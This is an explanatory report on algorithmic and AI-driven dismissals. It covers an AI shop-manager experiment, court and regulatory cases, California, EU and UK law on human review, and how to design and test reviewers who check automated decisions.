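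Three runs are too few to show how consistent a model is. A model that recommends dismissal 80 per cent of the time will do so in all three runs about half the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. The replay also tested the seven models on only one worker, who had a poor record. It therefore suggests that Luna's recommendation was not peculiar to one model, but it doesn't show that any of them can distinguish a justified dismissal from an unjustified one. To test this, Andon Labs would need to include workers who ought to keep their jobs, such as someone who was late 17 times because the rota on her phone was wrong.

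Petersson told Inc. that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Yet Luna's main fault was leniency, which Petersson partly blamed for the shop's losses of nearly $40,000, according to Ynet. A model that applies a written policy more consistently may be better at the job. Whether that is ruthless depends on the policy and on whether the worker can give their side first.

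The search for a replacement gives more reason for doubt. Luna wanted to hire an applicant who had changed jobs often and had missed the first interview. The models recommended hiring this person in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them what the dismissed worker had done, they asked for references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift and still recommended hiring the person, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. The applicant was rejected only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

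In both decisions, Luna's answer depended heavily on which facts someone had just given it. Colin has a similar weakness, but Andon Labs could correct Luna's with a reminder because its staff knew the worker's history and were watching Luna's decisions closely. A company with 500 shops probably couldn't give each agent that much attention.

Luna's employees disagreed about working for it. One told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". He confirmed the dismissal of his former colleague, whom he had found unreliable, and was not upset by it. Ynet reports that employees called working for an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". The shop had only a handful of employees, so neither view is strong evidence of how people in general would feel.

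### How the human role differed

Employers described the human role in whatever way helped them most. Amazon's lawyer played down the supervisors' role when answering a retaliation claim, but the company emphasised it to reporters. Uber emphasised its human reviewers because the law was stricter on decisions made without people. Andon Labs, which benefits from publicity about AI managers, credited Luna with a dismissal that the company's staff had prompted. An outsider trying to find out who decided has to ask what each person knew and could have changed, and needs better evidence than the employer's summary.

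The main thing missing in the Uber and Houston cases was information. Uber's reviewers had authority but did not hear from the driver. Houston's principals knew the teacher and could watch her work, but could not examine the score. At Andon Market, the staff could do a proper review because they had the shift records, Luna's messages and the legal authority to refuse. Wagner would probably call Uber's arrangement quasi-automation, but the label fits Andon Market poorly because its staff were steering the system.

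The cases also involve very different technology. EVAAS was a statistical model, Amazon's system could have run on simple thresholds, and Luna could discuss its reasons in plain English. This made Luna easier to question, but it also made its answers easier to steer. In each case, the software's sophistication did not determine whether the worker got a fair hearing.

### Why publicised failures cannot give an error rate

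These cases cannot provide an error rate, because they give neither the number of wrong decisions nor the total number of decisions. They also do not establish that any particular worker should have kept the job. The Amsterdam appeal concerned how Uber made its decisions and what it had to disclose, not whether the drivers had committed fraud. Smith did not have to find that any teacher's score was wrong, because his concern was that nobody could tell whether it was. The worker at Andon Market was, by every account, often late.

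The Baltimore case comes closest to giving an error rate, but 300 dismissals among about 2,500 staff is only a dismissal rate. The system was wrong in 1 per cent of its dismissals if three of the 300 had lost time to broken scanners, or in 30 per cent if 90 had, and the lawyer's letter is equally consistent with both figures.

Adding more news stories would not solve the problem, because cases become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. The Houston teachers had a union that could pay for years of litigation, and the Uber drivers were backed by a union and a data-rights group. The Baltimore letter exists because one man complained to a federal agency. A picker who is afraid of losing shifts, as Dana was, may never complain to anyone, so many wrongful dismissals never become public.

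A list of famous failures also leaves out the good decisions. When a supervisor cancels a faulty warning, the worker goes back to picking and the press doesn't hear about it. Counting only the famous failures would make almost any system look terrible, including one that made fewer mistakes than the managers it replaced. Managers who dismiss people without software also make mistakes, and few of those reach the newspapers.

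To estimate the rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of a company's dismissals and check each one against evidence from outside the system, such as fault logs and interviews with colleagues. The sample would also have to include workers the system flagged but a manager kept on. In Baltimore, an auditor could have started with 50 of the 300 files and the scanners' maintenance records.

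## What laws and AI developers' terms require of the human reviewer

Colin read only the system's summary of Dana's record before he approved her dismissal. Whether that was lawful depends on where the warehouse is and what year it was. Lawmakers in California, the EU and the UK have all tried to stop employers from having a person approve automated decisions without properly reviewing them, but they differ on what the reviewer must do.

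| Rule | What triggers it | What the reviewer must do | Authority the reviewer needs | What the worker learns | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on a system's output | Corroborate the output | Unspecified, but the employer can't use an output the reviewer finds wrong | Notice with the decision, and a description of their data on request | Labor commissioner, public prosecutors |
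| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Software that replaces human decision-making | Analyse the output and other relevant information | Power to change the decision | Notice before use | Privacy agency, attorney general |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by software | Step in if the worker asks | Power to change the decision | That software decides, and by what logic | Data protection authorities, courts |
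| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI used to evaluate, promote or dismiss | Oversee the system | Competence, training and authority | Notice before use, and an explanation on request | National authorities |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform decisions that software takes or supports | Decide on account closures, and review on request | Power to override | Written reasons | National authorities, courts |
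| UK data protection law | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Step in if the worker asks | Enough to make a real difference | Information about the decision | Data protection regulator, courts |

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers private and public employers of any size. Under the enacted text, as shown on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on a system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

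The employee must receive a written notice with the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about them that the system used.

Colin's approval would probably break this law, because he read only the system's own summary and didn't compare it with anything else. A court might even find that the warehouse relied solely on the software, since all he did was click to approve. The boundary between "primarily" and "solely" is vague, though. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted that employers had no clear guidance on it under an earlier bill with the same wording.

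But the warehouse could fix the problem with little effort. The Act lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the data "collected or used to produce the ADS output" or with other relevant information. Colin could spend two minutes in the scan log, confirm the summary's low scan count for Dana, and approve the dismissal without learning anything about her shoulder. Corroboration in this sense is much looser than checking an output against evidence from outside the system.

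CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, reads the Act more strictly, advising that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That would be good practice, but the Act lists these only as things that supporting information "may include", and the list follows an "or".

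Some items on the list may not be independent of the software either. Dana's personnel file contains the October warning, which the same software drafted from the same scanner's data. If Colin counts that warning as corroboration, he is using an earlier mistake by the system to confirm a later one. The Act permits but doesn't require an interview with the technician, which would be far better evidence.

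Dana's software also might not count as an automated decision system. The definition covers processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and excludes calculators and databases. Her employer could argue that the software acts as a calculator when it divides 800 by 9.5. The better argument is probably that the software does data analytics, because it analyses scans and recommends a dismissal, but no court has decided this.

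The same definition might exclude a case that legislators used to argue for the bill. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), retells a BBC story about Mr Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles. His former manager had been laid off and never renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system then classed him as an ex-employee, cancelled his pass and logins, and sent staff orders to escort him out. His new manager and a director could not stop it. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay. The Act excludes "identity and access management tools", and the software seems to have followed a fixed series of steps, so a company that repeated this mistake might argue that the Act did not apply.

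### How the bill became narrower

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the Act, had tried a year earlier with SB 7, which the legislature passed but Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) reproduces Newsom's reasons. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought its restrictions were too broad. For example, SB 7 would have banned using customer ratings as a system's main data, but Newsom argued that employers could use ratings to reward good work. HR Dive reported that he expected California's forthcoming privacy rules to deal with other parts of the problem.

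McNerney's second bill left out notices before use and notices to job applicants. Even so, it lost much more on its way through the legislature in 2026:

| | Earlier versions in 2026 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | The system "assists" the decision | The employer relies "primarily" on the system |
| Reviewer's task | Conduct an "independent investigation" | "Corroborate", possibly with the system's own data |
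| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| Worker's data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | Not allowed |

Losing the independent investigation matters most for Dana. Investigating independently would have required Colin to look beyond the scanner's data, most obviously at the fault log and the first-aid book. Removing deactivation and contractors matters most for app-based drivers, whose accounts software often controls. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that another late change authorised the labor commissioner, the state official in charge of wage and workplace law, to enforce the Act instead of requiring the commissioner to do so.

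The narrower trigger also lets the employer decide first whether the Act's review duties apply. Suppose the warehouse decides that it relied on Colin's judgement and that the software merely helped. It then sends no notice, and Dana never finds out that software proposed her dismissal. If a case reaches the authorities and they show that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Placing the burden on the employer is sensible because only the employer knows what Colin looked at, but the burden doesn't shift until someone suspects that software was involved.

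### Privacy rules that exempt a real review

California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover for-profit employers with more than $25 million in annual revenue, according to *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, a guide by Argento, Tran-Nguyen and Kelley, lawyers who advise employers. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about hiring, work allocation, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal.

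The rules don't apply to an employer if a human is sufficiently involved. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the three-part test: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with "any other information that is relevant", and have the authority to make or change the decision. Colin has the authority and probably understands the output, but he fails the second part because he didn't open the fault log, which was relevant.

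This means that, before using the software, Dana's employer should have assessed its privacy risks and given workers a notice explaining how it works. It also had to let them opt out unless it qualified for an exception, for example by offering an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. The dismissal is not illegal in itself, and if the warehouse had done all this, the rules would let it stand, subject to that appeal.

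The design gives employers a reason to review properly, because a real review spares them a good deal of paperwork. Argento and colleagues suggest that employers weigh the cost of changing their processes against the cost of complying. The danger is that a company will write a review policy, train its managers for an afternoon and then give them ten proposals to review at the end of a shift. The three-part test has no time requirement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency also deleted language from an earlier draft that would have made companies consider in their risk assessments whether they needed human involvement.

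### European data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as losing a job. Employers can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the worker's explicit consent. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their boss. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

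Colin's approval does not necessarily stop Dana's dismissal from counting as "solely" automated. Under European regulators' guidance, a token human gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam appeal judges took a similar view of Uber's reviewers in Kraków. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, the software's proposal to dismiss Dana might itself be an automated decision, even though Colin approved it afterwards.

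The GDPR is therefore stricter than SB 947 on managers who read only a summary. It also has much larger penalties, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Workers can go to court themselves, though this can take years, as it did for the Uber drivers.

### The AI Act and the law on platform work

The EU's AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. It classes AI that employers use to recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss people as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system.

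These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, so they would not yet protect Dana.

Even after that date, the Act might not prohibit Colin's approval. If his employer trained him, gave him the power to refuse and installed a clear override button, it would have a good argument that it had met Article 26, even though he read only the summary of the case. The Act would cover the machine-learned "risk of underperformance" score of 0.81, but it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which closely describes Dana's 90-item threshold. Lawmakers had reasons to focus on systems that are hard to explain, but a worker can lose her job just as easily because of a simple numerical rule.

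The Platform Work Directive is stricter about who decides. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Without that protection, a reviewer who expects her boss to penalise overrides, as managers did in Kremer's experiment, can't freely use her authority. The other rules largely ignore this problem.

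The directive does not cover warehouses like Dana's. It requires a human to make the decision but doesn't specify how much that person has to read, so a platform could try to comply by using a reviewer like Colin. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Directives generally bind private companies only through national laws, so a courier whose government missed the deadline may not be able to use the new rights against a platform yet.

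On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces. Under its plan, a human would always take decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, and its request does not oblige the Commission to act. Earlier that month, the Commission had begun consulting unions and employers on a possible Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics.

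### The UK and ordinary dismissal law

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, companies have been free to make most significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The decision Colin approved would probably count as solely automated, so Dana would be entitled to these safeguards, but they would not guarantee her job.

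Unfair dismissal law would help Dana more. A British employment tribunal asks whether the employer had a fair reason and acted reasonably. Under the Acas code, the official guide to disciplinary procedure, an employer should investigate, explain the problem to the worker, hold a meeting where she can bring a companion, and offer an appeal. Tribunals can raise compensation by up to 25 per cent if an employer unreasonably ignores the code. Colin did not investigate or meet Dana before he approved the dismissal, so the warehouse would have a weak defence however it measured her rate. She would generally need two years' service to claim, a period that falls to six months in January 2027.

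California has no equivalent for most private employees, whom an employer can usually dismiss without giving a reason. SB 947 is more valuable as a result, because it adds a check where there was none, but that check can also achieve less. If the reviewer finds the scanner fault and rejects the software's output, the employer can no longer use that output against Dana, but the Act does not stop it from dismissing her for another lawful reason or without giving a reason.

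### What AI developers require of their customers

Employers that build management tools on a commercial language model also agree to its developer's terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy bans customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment, unless a human supervises them. Anthropic's September 2025 policy treats employment decisions as high-risk and requires a qualified professional to review the output before anyone acts on it. However, Anthropic applies these requirements only where the output reaches consumers, so they may not cover a tool that only managers see.

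Colin's approval would arguably satisfy OpenAI's and Google's policies, since he is a human who reviewed a summary and neither policy specifies what a reviewer must examine. Anthropic's wording raises the question of whether a shift manager is a qualified professional in dismissals, but a human resources reviewer who read the same summary would miss the same things.

Developers have little chance of checking whether a manager has properly reviewed a decision. They scan for misuse and can cut off customers who break the rules, but they see only what passes through the model. If an employer asks a model to summarise Dana's record and recommend an outcome, the developer can't tell whether a manager then studied the fault log or just approved the recommendation. If the employer runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer receives no data. Dana could not normally enforce the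 terms either, because they are a contract between two companies. Nor do they apply to her employer's threshold software, which doesn't use a language model.

### Cost and enforcement

Employers opposed SB 947 mainly because of the work it would create. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association, whose letter the Senate committee quotes, accepted that a manager in a small firm can easily investigate one decision. But it argued that factories with thousands of workers constantly get routine flags about attendance and productivity, and that human resources staff would have to repeat work the software had already done. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned of higher costs and of lawsuits over technical violations, and objected to disclosing raw data from proprietary systems. Local governments worried about hospitals, where software can reveal that staff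 are stealing drugs. Disciplining staff based on what the software finds might trigger the review rules.

Some of these complaints were reasonable, and the final text addressed several of them by replacing raw data with a description and dropping workers' right to sue. The hospital example is less persuasive, because a nurse whom software flags for stealing drugs deserves a careful review more than most. She has a great deal to lose, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as a colleague who used her login.

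The strength of the complaint about duplicated work depends on the number of decisions. Amazon's Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 people over productivity in roughly a year. Spending an hour investigating each dismissal would take one person about eight weeks, which a site with 2,500 staff could spare. Warnings are more common, and an hour for each might be too much. Repeating the software's work would be pointless in either case, because the reviewer's job is to find out what the software could not record.

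Supporters had weak evidence on the size of the problem. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, cited a poll by ResumeBuilder, a CV-help website. In it, 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those said they let it decide without human input. The poll can't show how many Californians lose their jobs this way. Opponents gave no figure for how many reviews the law would require.

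Enforcement looks like the Act's weakest point. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can bring cases, but workers cannot sue under it, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office confirmed in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). An earlier version let them sue. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) reports an estimate that enforcement would cost the state at least millions of dollars a year. Without private lawsuits, the state has to do more of the enforcement, and an authority that is short of money may choose not to bring cases.

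The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour and costs the employer $20. If the penalty were the only risk, an employer that cared only about money would skip the review whenever it thought the chance of getting caught was below 4 per cent, since 4 per cent of $500 is $20. The authorities can also seek damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees, which might persuade a large company to be more careful. But they need to hear about the case first. A worker who receives the required notice at least knows whom to ask about the software, but an employer that skips the review has an obvious reason to skip the notice too.

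## How to design and test a human review

Lawmakers want a competent reviewer with the authority to change an automated decision, but they don't specify how many wrong decisions that person should catch. Employers can most easily measure the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject. The Dutch data protection regulator recommends tracking it, but only as a starting point, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. An employer can't tell from the override rate alone whether a reviewer is careful or rejects proposals at random.

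### Two reviewers and 1,000 proposals

Suppose a warehouse chain's software proposes 1,000 dismissals a year, and 100 of them are wrong under the company's own policy, mostly because a scanner failed or the worker was helping somebody. Two reviewers each check all 1,000. Reviewer A rejects 20 per cent of the wrong proposals and 2 per cent of the right ones. Reviewer B rejects 70 per cent of the wrong proposals and 5 per cent of the right ones. The last column of the table shows the average result if the company rejected 11.5 per cent of proposals by lottery.

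| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 100 | 20 | 70 | 11.5 |
| Right proposals rejected, out of 900 | 18 | 45 | 103.5 |
| Total overrides | 38 | 115 | 115 |
| Wrong dismissals that go through | 80 | 30 | 88.5 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0 |

The lottery has the same override rate as Reviewer B, but it lets through nearly three times as many wrongful dismissals. A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That rate might be too high, but a perfect reviewer in the invented warehouse would agree with the software 90 per cent of the time.

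Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides a better measure. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies it to people who decide with the help of an automated alarm. In the warehouse, the signal is a wrong proposal. Each file gives the reviewer an impression of how doubtful the proposal is. Wrong proposals look more doubtful on average, but some right ones look doubtful too. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

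d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right proposals that she rejects. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 20 per cent becomes −0.84 and 2 per cent becomes −2.05. The score d′ is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate, so Reviewer A scores −0.84 + 2.05, or about 1.2, and Reviewer B scores 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. The lottery scores zero because it rejects right and wrong proposals equally often.

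A reviewer also has a threshold, which is how doubtful a proposal must look before she rejects it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of accuracy and agreement can miss a change in this threshold. If the company told Reviewer A to reject more proposals, for example by setting an override quota, her threshold would change but she would be no better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. With her sensitivity still at 1.2, she could catch 70 wrong proposals only by also rejecting about 220 right ones, whereas Reviewer B would reject 45 right ones to catch the same number.

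The company should look at the two rates as well as d′, because one type of error ends a job that should have continued, while the other may keep a poor performer for a few more months.

### Which decisions need a person

The EDPS bases its advice on four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions through analysis and describe the research on human oversight as mixed. Regulators likewise have better evidence of how reviews fail than of which safeguards fix them.

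A company first has to decide where to use reviewers, because those asked to check everything may only glance at each case. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a worse problem in recruitment. Most employers the ICO dealt with thought that their software only supported managers' decisions. In one case study, the software marked candidates green, amber or red, and the manager had been trained to review them all. She concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them, although they had the most to lose from a mistaken score.

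The ICO expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards. This is clear evidence of a failure, but the ICO did not test whether assigning reviewers differently would have improved hiring.

A warehouse can sensibly decide which decisions need human review by how much is at stake. Every proposed dismissal needs a reviewer, but a shift rota probably doesn't if workers can swap shifts among themselves. Warnings are harder, because there are many of them and each can later support a dismissal, as Dana's did. To save time, the company could review each warning briefly when it is issued, then review it in full if the software uses it to support a proposed dismissal. Colin would then have had to look at October's dead scanner before he approved anything in November.

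The company shouldn't let the software choose which cases to refer. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot detect cases they can't handle. The software's arithmetic was correct for Dana's rate of 84, so nothing in the calculation marked the rate as uncertain.

Some systems should be fixed before a company pays anyone to review their proposals. If 600 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, the company should first change the threshold. The EDPS would rule out some tools altogether, including software marketed as able to recognise job applicants' emotions.

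### A judgement before the score

People who see a recommendation first tend to judge everything they see afterwards against it, which psychologists call anchoring. Expertise doesn't prevent this. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

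The obvious safeguard against over-reliance is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, calls this "cognitive forcing" and suggests it as a test of whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement. The EDPS says it can reduce automation bias in work that isn't urgent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several kinds of cognitive forcing in a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, and found that it could reduce over-reliance on AI. This safeguard therefore has better support than most, but the evidence comes from short tasks. A manager who does it every day may start to record judgements without thinking.

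Dismissal reviews present a further difficulty because the software sends Colin only the files of people it proposes to dismiss, so he knows its recommendation as soon as a file arrives. The Dutch draft suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. Colin might receive ten proposals mixed with five ordinary files, all without scores, and write down for each whether he would consider dismissal and why. He would then see which ones the software had proposed. The company would have to promise not to discipline the five extra workers as a result of the review.

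Comparing Colin's two answers would also help test the review. If he often changes his mind after seeing the proposal, and nearly always towards dismissal, the software is influencing him more than his files are.

Alternatively, software could leave out the recommendation, list the evidence for and against each explanation of a 12-minute gap, and let Colin decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* calls this kind of design hypothesis-driven and reports that people who used it kept a threshold similar to the one they had without AI.

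### Evidence from outside the system

A reviewer can detect an error only if some sign of it reaches her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates two conditions: the relevant cues must be available to her in time, and she must be able to notice them. Training and rest help a reviewer notice cues, but they could not have helped Colin see the fault log, because it wasn't on his screen.

The Dutch regulator gives an example close to Dana's, in which an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In its draft, the regulator tells employers to ask whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it.

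For each proposed dismissal, the warehouse could require the reviewer to read the equipment fault log, the first-aid book and the record of who was training new staff, and then speak to the worker and one other person from the same shift. A list like this works better than a general instruction to consider all the circumstances, because a tired reviewer can follow it and an auditor can check whether the reviewer did.

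More information isn't always better. According to the Dutch draft, requests for it can distress the person concerned, data protection law limits the use of sensitive data, and reviewers may bring in their own prejudices. The reviewer could ask whether anything made the shift harder than usual, and make clear that Dana won't lose shifts because of the answer. She doesn't need Dana's medical records.

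Employers sometimes give reviewers an explanation of the score instead, which is cheaper. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The explanation of Dana's score would be that 800 divided by 9.5 is 84, which is true and would probably reassure Colin.

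Outside evidence has the strongest support of any safeguard here, although that support is indirect. In the company experiments on overrides, managers added the most value when they had information that the system lacked. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment on dismissals, with only some reviewers required to consult outside records.

### Time and authority

Checking a fault log and making two telephone calls takes time. At six minutes per proposal, Reviewer A would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to review all 1,000. At 90 minutes per proposal, Reviewer B would need 1,500 hours, or most of a year.

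If time fully explains the difference between them, the extra 1,400 hours prevent 50 wrongful dismissals, at 28 hours each. At a labour cost of $40 an hour, that is $1,120 per job saved, which the worker would probably consider a low price. The company may recover part of it by not having to recruit and train a replacement.

The company could also spend more time on files that contain a warning sign, such as a long unexplained gap or a recent entry in the first-aid book. Suppose 300 of the files contain one, and 80 of the 100 wrong proposals are among them. Reviewing those files for 90 minutes each and the other 700 for six minutes each would take 520 hours. If reviewers performed like B on the first group and like A on the second, they would catch 56 + 4 = 60 wrong proposals. That is 10 fewer than Reviewer B catches, in about a third of the time. But the 20 wrongly accused workers in the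 second group would each have only a one-in-five chance of having the mistake caught, so someone would have to keep checking that the warning signs were the right ones.

An experiment with an AI reviewer illustrates why quick reviews miss errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked AI-written summaries of three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin. Some summaries contained one planted error. When the model could look up only one line of the companies' accounts, it caught a third of the errors. With nine lookups, it caught all of them. Every error it missed was in a figure it hadn't checked. The paper makes no claim about people, who get tired and can overlook a wrong number in front of them. But a manager with six minutes also has to choose which records to leave unopened.

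The Dutch regulator does not say how many minutes a review should take, because that depends on the decision. It tells employers to find out how many cases reviewers handle a day and whether they must meet a minimum. Targets can make a formal review worthless. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

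A reviewer may also have formal authority but no practical way to use it. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, a manager gets an alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to correct the system. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" also limits what a reviewer can do. Colin should be able to correct the 12 minutes, put the case on hold while he finds the technician, or offer Dana lighter work until her shoulder heals. Robodebt and the Dutch draft support the safeguard by showing what happens without it, but neither measures how many more errors reviewers catch when they get more time.

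### Protecting reviewers who disagree

A reviewer may find an error and approve the output anyway. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Managers in the laboratory also paid people less when they departed from a recommendation, even if they were justified in doing so.

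An employer might punish Reviewer B's good work without meaning to. She wrongly rejects 45 proposals a year, while Reviewer A wrongly rejects only 18. Those mistakes are visible because the workers stay and keep missing their targets. Reviewer A's 80 missed errors are much harder to see because the workers have left. A boss who judges reviewers by the mistakes he notices will conclude that Reviewer A is better, and Reviewer B will soon learn to approve more proposals.

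The Dutch draft says that reviewers should be able to go against the algorithm without being punished for a mistake. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, adds that reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior managers, with reporting lines that reflect this. At the warehouse, that means the reviewer shouldn't report to the person responsible for the pick rate. The company could also judge reviewers by whether they examined the required evidence rather than by how any single case turned out. When a review fails, the EDPS wants the organisation to investigate causes such as too many alerts or poor procedures before it blames the reviewer.

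A second reviewer can make disagreement less risky. The second person can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answers. The EDPS notes that separate decisions reduce the influence of the first judgement. They also make disagreement a normal result of the procedure, so nobody has to contradict a colleague.

Suppose two people like Reviewer A decided separately and either could block a dismissal. Each would miss 80 per cent of the 100 wrong proposals, so if their misses were unrelated, both would miss 64 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and together they would catch 36. Their misses are probably related if both read the same scanner data. The second reviewer would help more if she spoke to the worker while the first checked the records.

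Protecting reviewers is a reasonable response to a well-documented problem. A written promise is probably not enough, because reviewers are likely to pay more attention to what happened to the last colleague who said no.

### Reasons for approval

Many systems make approval easier than refusal, and regulators can reinforce this by accident. The EDPS suggests that reviewers may have to explain why they rejected an output, and the ICO asks employers to log overrides with the reasons. If a company required reasons only for rejections, a busy manager could avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the system. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the ICO gives a better rule, which is to log human review decisions in general, including what the reviewer considered.

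Reviewers could use the same short form for both outcomes. They would record what they checked outside the system, what they found, and what the worker said. For Dana's dismissal, Colin would have had to write "fault log: not opened" and "worker: not contacted" above his signature. He might have approved it anyway, but an auditor could have spotted the missing checks within a minute. The company could also compare the form with the fault log's access records.

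This safeguard has the least direct evidence behind it. Neither regulator cites a trial in which some reviewers had to justify agreement and others didn't. The main danger is that reviewers paste the same sentence into every form, especially if they have hundreds to fill in and nobody reads them.

### Three months of reviewing

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months, long enough for reviewing to become routine. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five a week as part of their ordinary job.

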